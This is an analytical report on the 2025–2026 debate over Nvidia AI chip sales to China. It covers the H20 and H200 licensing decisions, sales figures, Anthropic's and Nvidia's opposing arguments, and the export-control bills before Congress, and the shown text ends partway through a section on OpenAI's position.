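# AI Labs and the Debate over Nvidia Chip Sales to China, 2025–2026

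## What was banned, allowed and sold, April 2025 to November 2026

Nvidia designs most of the chips on which developers train and run large AI models. Since October 2022 the United States, citing national security, has required a Commerce Department export licence to ship the strongest of these chips to China. Between April 2025 and January 2026 the Trump administration stopped sales of one Nvidia chip, the H20, then allowed them again, then asked for a share of the revenue, and finally approved sales of a much stronger chip, the H200. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly disagrees with some leaders of the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, over whether such sales should happen at all. Much of that argument is about what the chips can do and how many of them reached China.

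### The chips

Nvidia made the H20 because of US export rules. The 2022 controls were based on both a chip's processing power and the speed of its links to other chips, so Nvidia sold China a version of its flagship H100 with slower links. In October 2023 the Commerce Department closed that route by dropping link speed and restricting chips based on their processing power and how densely they pack it. The rules score processing power by multiplying the operations a chip performs each second (in trillions) by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 scores about 15,800 and the H20 about 2,370, just under the 2,400 at which the 2023 rules begin to restrict chips of the H20's density.

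Those rules set no limit on memory, and there Nvidia held little back.

| Chip | Processing power (trillion 8-bit operations per second) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 96 | 4.0 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 141 | 4.8 |
| B30A (proposed) | about 2,250–2,500 | about 144 | about 4 |

Press figures for these chips often differ, usually because Nvidia's datasheets list speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros in a model and doubles the headline number. The table lists speeds without sparsity. Nvidia never published a datasheet for the B30A, so its row is an estimate based on half the figures for the B300, a full-strength chip of the newer Blackwell generation. Press reports described the B30A as having one of the B300's two processor dies and half its memory.

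The H20 has about 15% of the H100's processing power but reads data from memory faster. This suits it to inference, the running of a finished model. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read every active parameter from memory. For a model with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each, the H20 needs 17.5 milliseconds to read the 70 GB and about half a millisecond to do the arithmetic, so its processors are idle most of the time. It can write at most 57 tokens a second for a single user, compared with about 48 for the H100.

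The H20's advantage shrinks as users are added. One pass through memory can serve many conversations at once, but the H20's processors become the bottleneck at around 40 conversations and the H100's at around 300. A single H100 would rarely get near 300, because holding this model leaves it only 10 GB for conversations, against 26 GB on the H20. The H20 is also slow at processing long prompts, since a chip processes all the words of a prompt together and the work is mostly arithmetic. Training is also mostly arithmetic, so the H20 is a poor substitute for an H100 there. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the H20 is valuable to Chinese technology firms because it is useful for inference and has high-bandwidth memory.

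The H200 has the full processing power of the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20, and more memory and bandwidth than either chip.

### The H20 ban, the reversal and the 15% share

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The government notified the company directly and did not publish a new rule. The requirement was in effect a ban, because no licences followed for three months. In April Nvidia warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for stock it could no longer sell and purchases it had committed to. In its results for the quarter ended 27 April, Nvidia (2025) put the charge at $4.5 billion. It also reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales before the notice and another $2.5 billion that it could not ship, and it expected to lose about $8 billion in H20 sales the following quarter.

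Huang met President Trump in July, and within days Nvidia announced that the government had assured it that it would receive licences. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes a quiet reversal three months after the halt.

In August, Trump confirmed that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China, and that AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, would do the same for its own chip. Lawyers and former officials immediately doubted that the government could charge for an export licence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the licensing system, forbids fees for submitting or processing a licence application. The Constitution also bars Congress from taxing exports. In 1998 the Supreme Court applied that bar to a harbour charge on exported cargo, ruling that a charge set as a percentage of the cargo's value was a tax, not payment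 for a service. A 15% cut of sales looks similar. The government's best defence was that Nvidia had agreed to pay voluntarily, though a company that can get a licence only by agreeing has little choice. A legal challenge also faced a practical obstacle, because Nvidia had the clearest standing to sue but strong reasons not to.

Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors on 27 August that the government had not published a regulation codifying the 15% revenue share, according to Fortune (2025). Officials had expressed "an expectation" of the money, in the words SiliconANGLE quoted from the call. The share appears never to have become a rule, and it soon hardly mattered because there was so little revenue to share.

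### The scaled-down Blackwell

On the same August call, Nvidia repeated its request to sell China a modified chip from the Blackwell generation, Fortune reported. Trump had already said that month that he might allow a Blackwell with 30% to 50% of its performance removed. The B30A, which is half a B300, fits that description. By the table's measure, it has about eight times the processing power of the H20 and somewhat more than the H100. Its lead over the H100 is larger for models that run in 4-bit arithmetic, which Blackwell supports but the previous generation, Hopper, does not.

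Before meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea at the end of October 2025, Trump said that Nvidia's Blackwell chips might come up. Afterwards he said that the two had discussed China's purchases of American chips but not Blackwell, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In early November the White House said that it was not interested in selling Blackwell chips to China at that time, which left room for a later change.

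### The H200 approval

In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could instead sell the H200, the best chip of the older generation, to approved customers in China. The United States would receive 25% of the proceeds. The decision followed months of lobbying by Huang.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the licensing system, turned the announcement into a rule in January 2026. Until then, its default was to refuse applications for chips of this class. Under the new rule, according to ABC News, BIS reviews applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case, subject to security and supply requirements. The rule covers chips that score below 21,000 on the processing measure described above and have less than 6.5 TB per second of memory bandwidth. The H200 is well within these limits, but the B30A would exceed the processing limit,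 with a score somewhere between 27,000 and 30,000 in 4-bit arithmetic.

An applicant must show that American buyers will not face a shortage, and it may ship to China no more than half the volume of the product that it sells in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before shipment. The Chinese buyer must have procedures to prevent unauthorised users from accessing the chips remotely, and may not use them for military purposes.

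The government also found a firmer legal basis for its 25% share than it had for the 15%. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips bound for China would not ordinarily enter the United States. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) describes how the H200 arrangement routes them through the country, where the government collects its share as a tariff on entry. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports but not on imports. A critic can still object that a duty on goods that enter only to be re-exported is in effect an export tax, but the 25%, unlike the 15%, rests on a published tariff.

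### What Nvidia sold

Some reports describe hundreds of thousands of approved chips, while others describe no sales. Most of the apparent contradiction comes from mixing up approvals, deliveries and revenue. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in January and is named for that calendar year, so its third quarter of fiscal 2027 closed on 25 October 2026.

Nvidia sold few H20s after the July 2025 reversal. It made no H20 sales to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended that month, though it sold about $650 million worth to a customer outside China and reversed $180 million of the earlier write-down. According to Fortune, Nvidia thought in August that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if "geopolitical" issues cleared. They did not, partly because Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying. According to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025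 earnings call, H20 sales were about $50 million for the quarter and the large orders never materialised.

H200 sales started just as slowly. On 20 May 2026, just after Huang returned from a trip to China with Trump, Nvidia said that it was still getting no data-centre revenue from the country, according to Fortune (2026). By then, BIS had cleared sales to more than ten Chinese companies, but Beijing had not yet approved the imports, according to MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026).

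On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licence records for AI chip sales to China. Applicants had asked to sell 3.4 million chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals run from December 2025 through May 2026 and cover AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, which leaves about 607,000 for other buyers. But the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so the total does not show how many chips reached China.

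Nvidia shipped its first H200s to China in the quarter ended 26 July 2026, and they made up less than 1% of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue, according to TNW's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026). Those sales were therefore worth less than $890 million. Nvidia (2026) assumed no revenue from data-centre processors in China for the next quarter, which ended on 25 October, but it sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there. "Hopper" covers both the H20 and the H200, but the H200 probably accounts for most of the money because it was the chip Chinese buyers were waiting for by then.

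China's licensed purchases of $2.4 billion were only about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. They were also about a third of the $7.1 billion in H20s that Nvidia sold or had ready to sell to China in the quarter when the ban began. A 25% tariff on the full $2.4 billion would bring the government about $600 million.

The sales stopped on 17 November 2026. Kress, interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, told investors that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

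The same Reuters report says that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, while several big Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Most of that stock cannot be in Nvidia's sales figures, because even if all licensed revenue since the spring had come from those 600,000 chips, they would have sold for about $5,500 each, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. With so many chips held in Hong Kong, Nvidia had little reason to send more.

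Washington also issued new export restrictions the day before the call, Technopolis News reported. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how the government moved that month to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the Nvidia chips they could not legally buy. On the day of the call, Nvidia's board set up a committee on national security and export controls. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, spoke of national security dynamics "making major changes in our marketplace", in a Bloomberg story that Deccan Chronicle ran as *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The blocked imports are the best-supported explanation, since they had held sales down all year, but Kress did not confirm any of these explanations.

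Nvidia reinstated Huang later in November, and he testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. There was still no report by then that licensed shipments had resumed.

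## The case against selling: Anthropic and the bills it backs

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has campaigned against chip sales to China more openly than any other frontier lab. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the reasoning in January 2025, three months before the H20 ban. The company has since made the same case to the Commerce Department and Congress, and in September 2026 it left one of Washington's main technology trade groups over the issue.

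### Why compute, and why now

Amodei wrote *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* shortly after R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, came close to the best American models at a far lower reported cost. Some commentators concluded that export controls had failed. Amodei argued that the controls now mattered more.

He began with scaling laws, the finding that models improve steadily as developers spend more compute on training them. In his illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Better methods keep lowering the cost of reaching any given level of ability, he guessed by about fourfold a year. But he argued that more capable models are so valuable that developers spend as much as before, or more, on training better ones, so greater efficiency does not reduce their demand for chips.

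On this view, DeepSeek had not broken the trend. It reported spending about $6 million to train V3, the model underlying R1. Amodei said Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions to train, which would make V3 roughly three to eight times cheaper. A year of ordinary progress would cut the cost by a factor of four. V3 was also somewhat weaker, which he counted as another factor of two, so an eightfold saving would have been normal. He gave no exact figure for Sonnet, and outsiders cannot check the comparison closely.

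Amodei then forecast that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Building it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He expected American companies to have the chips. If Chinese companies had them too, both countries would have such AI, and China might pull ahead by directing more of its talent and money to military uses. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a while, and they might make their lead last because AI can help build better AI. Amodei concluded that only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting millions of chips.

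Amodei did not expect export controls to stop every shipment. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion, and he thought smugglers could hide trade on that scale but not $10 billion or $100 billion of it. A million chips at the same price, about $20,000 each, would cost $20 billion. Some of DeepSeek's chips were H20s, which Nvidia could still legally sell to China, and Amodei wrote that the government should ban those sales.

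His argument depends heavily on his forecast of when the decisive AI systems will arrive. Controls give China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry, so their benefit may shrink over time. If the systems arrive by 2027, China's industry will not have caught up and this drawback hardly matters. If they arrive ten years later, it might outweigh the benefit. When Anthropic restated the case in 2026, it described two possible outcomes for 2028. In one, democracies have a commanding lead because policymakers tightened the controls. In the other, China is competitive near the frontier because policymakers failed to build on the lead or loosened the controls.

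### The evidence in the April filing

On 29 April 2025 Anthropic sent the Commerce Department its comments on the Diffusion Framework, a Biden-era rule that limited chip exports to most of the world. *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) relies heavily on remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who named "the embargo on high-end chips" as his company's main constraint. Liang also said that Chinese companies needed twice the computing power of American ones for the same results, and up to four times as much once he counted gaps in data efficiency.

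Those multiples are weaker evidence for Anthropic's case. According to Liang, part of the fourfold gap came from getting less out of the data, which export rules did not cause. Yet Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a summary published the next day, attributed the whole two-to-fourfold burden to chip restrictions.

The filing also cites Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the compute behind large models. Epoch estimated that since late 2021 American labs had increased their training compute fivefold a year and Chinese labs threefold. At those rates, the gap grows about 4.6-fold in three years. But Chinese growth slowed almost a year before the first chip controls of October 2022, so the controls cannot explain the whole slowdown.

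Anthropic expected the gap to keep growing because the export limits stay fixed while American chips improve. It cited an estimate that by 2027 training could cost ten times as much on older, export-compliant chips as on current ones. According to the same filing, chips have doubled in power about every two years, which is less than a sixfold increase over five years. The tenfold estimate must be based on faster progress, or on an export chip that was well behind to begin with.

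Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, was not close to filling the gap. According to the filing, Huawei's newest chip has half the processing power per watt of Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell product, and only about 20% of the chips of its previous model were made without defects.

### From the H20 ban to the H200

Anthropic had asked the White House in March 2025 to control the H20, and in the April filing it called the new ban "an important step". It noted that Nvidia had shipped a million H20s to China in 2024 and that Chinese companies had ordered another 1.3 million before the ban. Those 2.3 million chips have the combined processing power of only about 345,000 H100s, but the memory bandwidth of about 2.7 million. The H20 was therefore a greater concern for inference, which depends more on memory bandwidth, than for training.

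The filing's main request was that the government keep the Diffusion Framework and tighten it. The administration rescinded the framework two weeks later.

Nvidia responded to a sentence in which Anthropic said smugglers had hidden processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed graphics chips alongside live lobsters. An Nvidia spokesperson said American firms should innovate "rather than tell tall tales", according to Nolan (2025) in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*. The spokesperson also accused Anthropic of trying to manipulate regulators to win in AI. Anthropic replied that national security was "bigger than the interest of any single company" and that shell companies and smuggling were well documented.

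Anthropic took both stories from press reports, which its footnotes cite, but they were badly chosen. The woman with the fake baby bump was carrying about 200 Intel desktop processors, which have little to do with AI. Another case in the filing involved 53,000 chips worth $12 million, or about $226 each, far too cheap for chips like the H100. A third case was much more relevant, because Singapore prosecutors alleged a $390 million fraud involving servers with Nvidia chips.

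Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who speaks for the company on policy, testified to a House committee that June. In his written answers, published by U.S. Congress (2025), he noted that DeepSeek reported training V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, and had probably bought them before the October 2023 rules stopped their sale. That fits Amodei's claim that DeepSeek succeeded with chips the controls did not yet cover. A sceptic could reply that DeepSeek still came close to the frontier with a chip designed to hold it back.

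When the administration reversed the H20 ban in July, Anthropic said it was concerned and urged the government to keep the controls. By then its argument had moved from training to inference. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, perform better with more compute for each task, and Anthropic wrote that a chip's memory bandwidth limits that compute. It conceded that Huawei made chips with more raw processing power than the H20. But Huawei could not make enough of them, and no Chinese-made chip matched the H20's bandwidth. Anthropic also rejected the idea that selling American chips would divert the Chinese government from pursuing self-reliance.

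The H20's bandwidth does give it an advantage, but that advantage shrinks when each chip serves many users at once, as large commercial services try to do. China's chip shortage is a stronger argument against selling, because a country that cannot make enough chips gains from every shipment.

The 15% revenue share that followed in August did not affect this argument, because a payment to the US government does not change what a chip can do in China. The proposed B30A would have strengthened the argument, because that chip would have been useful for training as well as inference.

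In October the charge of self-interest came from David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, who wrote that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay by Clark about his fear of increasingly powerful AI, and was complaining mainly about state AI laws, not chips. A week later Amodei published a statement listing the policies on which Anthropic agreed with the administration. He said it would make no sense for Anthropic to harm start-ups, because tens of thousands of them were its customers. He also pointed out that Anthropic had stopped selling its services to Chinese-controlled companies, which cost it revenue.

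In July 2026, Amodei denied a similar accusation, that Anthropic had lobbied to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO denies seeking open-weights ban, outlines national security priorities*). Anthropic does stand to gain if Chinese competitors are short of chips, so it is reasonable to suspect its motives, but they don't affect whether the argument about compute is correct.

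Amodei used his strongest language about the H200. In January 2026, days after BIS issued its rule, he told Bloomberg's editor-in-chief at Davos that shipping the chips would be "a big mistake". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) quotes him as saying it was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) reports that he extended the comparison to boasting that Boeing had made the casings. Nvidia, whose main business he was attacking, had by then agreed to invest in Anthropic.

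Amodei's comparison of selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons fits the H200 poorly. The chip has many civilian uses, and a buyer needs many thousands of them, as well as skilled engineers, to train a frontier model. The comparison better fits what Amodei thinks such a model will soon be able to do. A week later, he urged Congress to cut off the chip supply chain to authoritarian governments while the American lead in manufacturing lasted, according to *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Chips To China Is Like Selling Nukes* (Mishra, 2026).

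### The GAIN AI Act

Some members of Congress had already tried to limit the president's power to approve sales. The GAIN AI Act would have required Nvidia and AMD to offer their powerful AI chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025). The Senate passed it in October 2025 as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill.

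The bill would have restricted exports only while American buyers wanted more chips than Nvidia could supply, as they did in 2025, rather than banning them outright, so its supporters could present it as economic policy. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, as saying that chipmakers needed to sell to American companies before selling to countries of concern.

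That November, the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft publicly supported the bill and that officials in Amazon's cloud division had privately told Senate staff they also supported it. Both companies rent out Nvidia chips, and the bill would have given them higher priority as buyers. Nvidia responded that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world, and that the bill would solve a problem that did not exist. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade group, also objected, telling Congress that complying would "indefinitely pause legitimate global commerce" (SIA, 2025).

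In early December 2025, after heavy lobbying by Nvidia, congressional negotiators left the measure out of the final defence bill. Trump announced the H200 approval within days. The January licensing rule kept part of the idea by requiring exporters to show that American buyers will not face a shortage. But BIS can rewrite the rule whenever the administration changes its mind, and the 2026 bills are largely an attempt to remove that power.

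### AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH

In a coalition letter that June, FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favours tight controls, listed four ways China could erode the American lead: smuggling, remote use of chips abroad, domestic production with equipment from US allies, and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's output). The three bills that Anthropic supports deal with all of these except distillation.

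**The AI OVERWATCH Act** covers direct sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–2 on 21 January 2026, the day after Amodei's Davos interview. The committee's version would have banned sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026). Negotiators later cut the period to 18 months. Congress would get 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips, such as the H200, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The December version also covers Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, a practice the administration moved to stop by regulation in November.

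The ban would change little at first, because the government does not currently allow Blackwell sales to China. It is meant to stop a president from allowing them later, as Trump considered doing in 2025. The performance limit in the final text would determine whether the ban covers a cut-down chip like the B30A.

The 30-day review is probably weaker than it sounds. It is modelled on the law on arms sales, under which Congress must pass a joint resolution to block a sale and the president can veto the resolution. Congress has never stopped an arms sale that way. Under the review, Congress would still learn about licences before exporters could use them, whereas the public learned of the H200 approvals only when the committee's chairman released the records in November 2026. Lawfare describes a bipartisan bill that national security experts praised and the White House's AI adviser criticised.

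To curb smuggling, the **Chip Security Act** would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Companies would also have to alert the government when they detect diversion, one of the bill's sponsors said at the hearing where Clark testified (U.S. Congress, 2025). The House committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports it.

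The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group for large technology companies, opposes the mandate. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, ITI accepted that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify where their chips are, but argued that a government requirement would make American technology look like an instrument of the state and push foreign customers towards alternatives. That is a serious concern in countries that already distrust Washington, though customers may distrust the tracking about as much if the supplier requires it instead of the law. Nvidia itself announced in late November that it would require cloud companies outside the United States to adopt software that can track its processors.

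**The MATCH Act** would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment from ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and would give US allies 150 days to align their controls with American ones. An earlier version would have banned the servicing of restricted machines already in China. Faisal reports that, after negotiations, companies would instead need US permission to service them.

Anthropic's argument depends on this bill as much as on the other two, because withholding Nvidia's chips achieves little once China can make good ones in large numbers. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra, a former Biden administration official, planned to tell Congress that existing equipment controls were "working but not well enough", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI*.

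### The break with the trade group and the 2027 defence bill

In July 2026 the three bills went into the manager's amendment to the Senate's fiscal 2027 NDAA, a package of changes that the bill's leaders add together. Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) called this a big win for China hawks. On 3 September ITI asked the Armed Services Committees of both chambers to remove all three bills. It argued that they would weaken American dominance in world markets and called the 18 months in the AI OVERWATCH Act "an eternity".

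Anthropic resigned from ITI, as Curi (2026) reported on 8 September in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*. An ITI spokesperson confirmed the reason and said that opposition to the bills was the "broad consensus position" of its members, who include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. Those companies' own views may be less uniform. In a 2025 letter against chip export limits, ITI noted that it was giving its members' collective opinion, not the position of any one company.

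The White House's position was unclear. Semafor reported in August that it opposed the bills, while Curi reported that it had given technical assistance on them before they went into the Senate package. The two reports are compatible, because officials sometimes help draft a bill they dislike to limit the damage. Three groups on the right, American Compass, Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation, had pressed House leaders to keep the bills.

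Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that by mid-October the full House had passed its NDAA, while the Senate's version had only cleared committee. The remaining obstacle was Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. On 3 December he signalled his support for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal, citing Bloomberg, reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures.

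The bills are therefore further along than the GAIN AI Act was a year earlier, when negotiators dropped it at this stage. They are not yet law. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not yet released the final text, which both chambers must pass and the president must sign. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, and the president would have to veto the whole defence bill to stop the chip measures.

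## The case for selling: Nvidia, and the labs that doubted controls or kept quiet

Nvidia argues that China will build advanced AI with or without American chips, so a ban does little to slow China and deprives the United States of customers and influence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, shares some of these doubts about export controls. OpenAI has also supported controls, but it reportedly stopped pressing for them for part of 2026.

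### Huang's argument

Huang made much of the case on Nvidia's earnings call of 28 May 2025, seven weeks after the H20 ban. He told investors that about half of the world's AI researchers are in China and that the country already has AI. The open question, he said, was whether one of the largest AI markets would run on American platforms. US policy had been based on the assumption that China could not make AI chips, which he called "clearly wrong".

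On this view, a ban helps Huawei much as a very high tariff would. Chinese companies that would rather buy from Nvidia have to buy at home. Their money pays for Huawei's next design, and their engineers find faults in its software. Larger orders also give its factories the practice to make fewer defective chips. Huawei can then sell the improved product abroad. Huang said shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad". According to Windows Central's *I'm worried about China*, he also said it would be "a grave mistake" to let non-American chips become the global standard.

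A ban can lose Nvidia developers as well as sales. Developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a platform it has built up since 2007, and many AI tools depend on it. Moving a model to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retuning code, so few developers do it unless they have to, as they do under a ban. Once they have done the work, they have less reason to come back, and their fixes improve Huawei's tools for other users. Chinese companies also release many of the most popular open-weight models. If they tune those models for Huawei's chips first, users in other countries have a reason to buy those chips too.

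Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, made the same argument in July 2025, when he said the aim was to sell China enough that its developers "get addicted to the American technology stack". Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, report that Huang has largely convinced Trump and Lutnick that selling China less powerful chips keeps it dependent on the United States and stops it from developing alternatives.

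Chinese developers will stay with Nvidia only if its chip is clearly better than Huawei's, but a chip that good is also more useful for the purposes that worry Anthropic. The H20 was a compromise between keeping developers and limiting those uses. The H200 is much stronger, so it is more likely to keep developers but also carries more risk. Huang told reporters in December 2025 that Chinese customers would not accept degraded chips. Keeping developers on American technology would therefore require the United States to keep raising the limit on chip performance as Huawei improves.

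Nvidia also argues that Chinese revenue pays for American research. In fiscal 2025, its last full year before the H20 ban, it earned about $17 billion in China and Hong Kong, 13% of its revenue, and spent roughly a tenth of its total revenue on research and development. At that rate, Chinese sales paid for about $1.7 billion of research. But Nvidia can clearly pay for its research without them. By autumn 2026 it was selling more than $100 billion of data-centre products a quarter, almost none of them in China. Huang has valued the Chinese market at $50 billion a year, which would add about 12% to those sales.

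Huang rejected the objection that the chips would help China's military. He told CNN in July 2025 that the military would not rely on American technology because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. This is a reasonable point, but it weakens his main argument. If the risk of a cut-off keeps the Chinese military away from Nvidia, it also gives Beijing a reason to keep its AI companies away, even if their developers may prefer CUDA. Beijing did discourage those companies from buying the H20.

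### Lobbying the White House and Congress

On 4 April 2025, Huang attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. Officials had worked on H20 restrictions for months and were ready to impose them as early as the following week. After the dinner, the White House put the plan on hold, according to *Trump administration backs off Nvidia H20 chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*, an NPR report carried by Michigan Public. One of NPR's sources said the change came after Nvidia promised new investment in American AI data centres. NPR could not establish whether Huang spoke to Trump that evening. On 9 April, five days after the dinner, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China.

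Huang had more success when he met Trump at the White House on 10 July. Four days later, Nvidia announced that it would get its licences. The timing suggests that the meeting mattered, but Lutnick also tied the decision to trade talks in which the United States wanted rare-earth magnets from China. In August, Trump said he had asked Huang for 20% of the H20 revenue and settled for 15%.

That autumn Nvidia focused on opposing the GAIN AI Act, which would have put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones. By 20 November 2025, White House officials were urging members of Congress to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025). Huang met Trump again on 3 December and talked to Republican senators the same day. Within a week, negotiators had dropped the bill and Trump had approved H200 sales to China.

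Some think-tank analysts also opposed the bill. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objects that the bill would restrict even older chips that Nvidia designed to comply with earlier rules, and says these chips pose no threat to national security. This takes one side of the H20 dispute for granted, since Anthropic argues that a compliant chip can be valuable for inference. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* recommends more clean energy for AI, policies to attract engineers and support for innovation, all of which the United States could pursue while still limiting exports.

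Nvidia also worked through the Semiconductor Industry Association, which had objected to the GAIN AI Act. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel and a longtime member of the association's board, helped direct the association's lobbying. Sources told CBS that he spoke with government officials, including Lutnick, several times a day. The effort to preserve the industry's sales to China cost nearly $10.5 million, a figure that does not measure Nvidia's own spending. Because Teter helped direct the lobbying, the association's objections add little independent support to Nvidia's.

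In 2026 the fight moved to the three chip bills in the Senate's defence package. According to Forkast, Huang publicly opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review chip licences, saying it would make American firms less competitive. A former congressional staff member who dealt with Nvidia for several months called the company the biggest opponent of both that bill and the Chip Security Act, in a Reuters story published by The Straits Times as *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026). Nvidia declined to comment. According to the same story, Huang and Nvidia denied that smuggling was happening until the Justice Department brought indictments in 2025. That denial weakens their case against tracking chips more than their case for licensed sales.

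By late September, Nvidia and AMD had stepped up their contacts with the White House and senior Commerce Department officials, asking the administration to remove or soften the measures. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) attributes this to a Politico report of 29 September. The companies argued that broad restrictions would speed up China's efforts to make its own chips and shut American firms out of a large market. Huang and Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, had attended the state dinner for Xi Jinping a week earlier, and Huang was due at the White House on the day the report appeared. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who wanted to stop Nvidia's advanced chip sales to China, had asked Trump to confirm that Huang would not take part in negotiations with Xi.

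This campaign has gone worse for Nvidia than the one in 2025. By early December, House and Senate leaders had reportedly agreed to include the measures.

### OpenAI's changing position

OpenAI, like Anthropic, at first supported chip controls on China. In its March 2025 proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan, it supported keeping China under "strict export controls", according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia*. The two companies disagreed about the rest of the world. OpenAI wanted changes to the Diffusion Framework so that American AI could spread faster among friendly countries, while Anthropic wanted the framework tightened.

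Altman sounded much less sure at a dinner with reporters in San Francisco on 14 August 2025, four days after news of the 15% revenue share broke. When a reporter asked whether it would be reassuring if fewer chips reached China, he answered, "My instinct is that doesn't work", according to CNBC. Buntz (2025) reports in *Altman warns U.S. AI lead slipping to China* that Altman thought the United States was misjudging the speed and breadth of China's progress.

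His reasons, as quoted by Windows Central, were that the government might control one product and find that it was "maybe not the right thing", and that people might "build fabs [chip factories] or find other workarounds". Windows Central suggests that the workarounds could include smuggling, and cites a Financial Times report that about $1 billion of Nvidia chips entered China illegally in the three months after the H20 ban.

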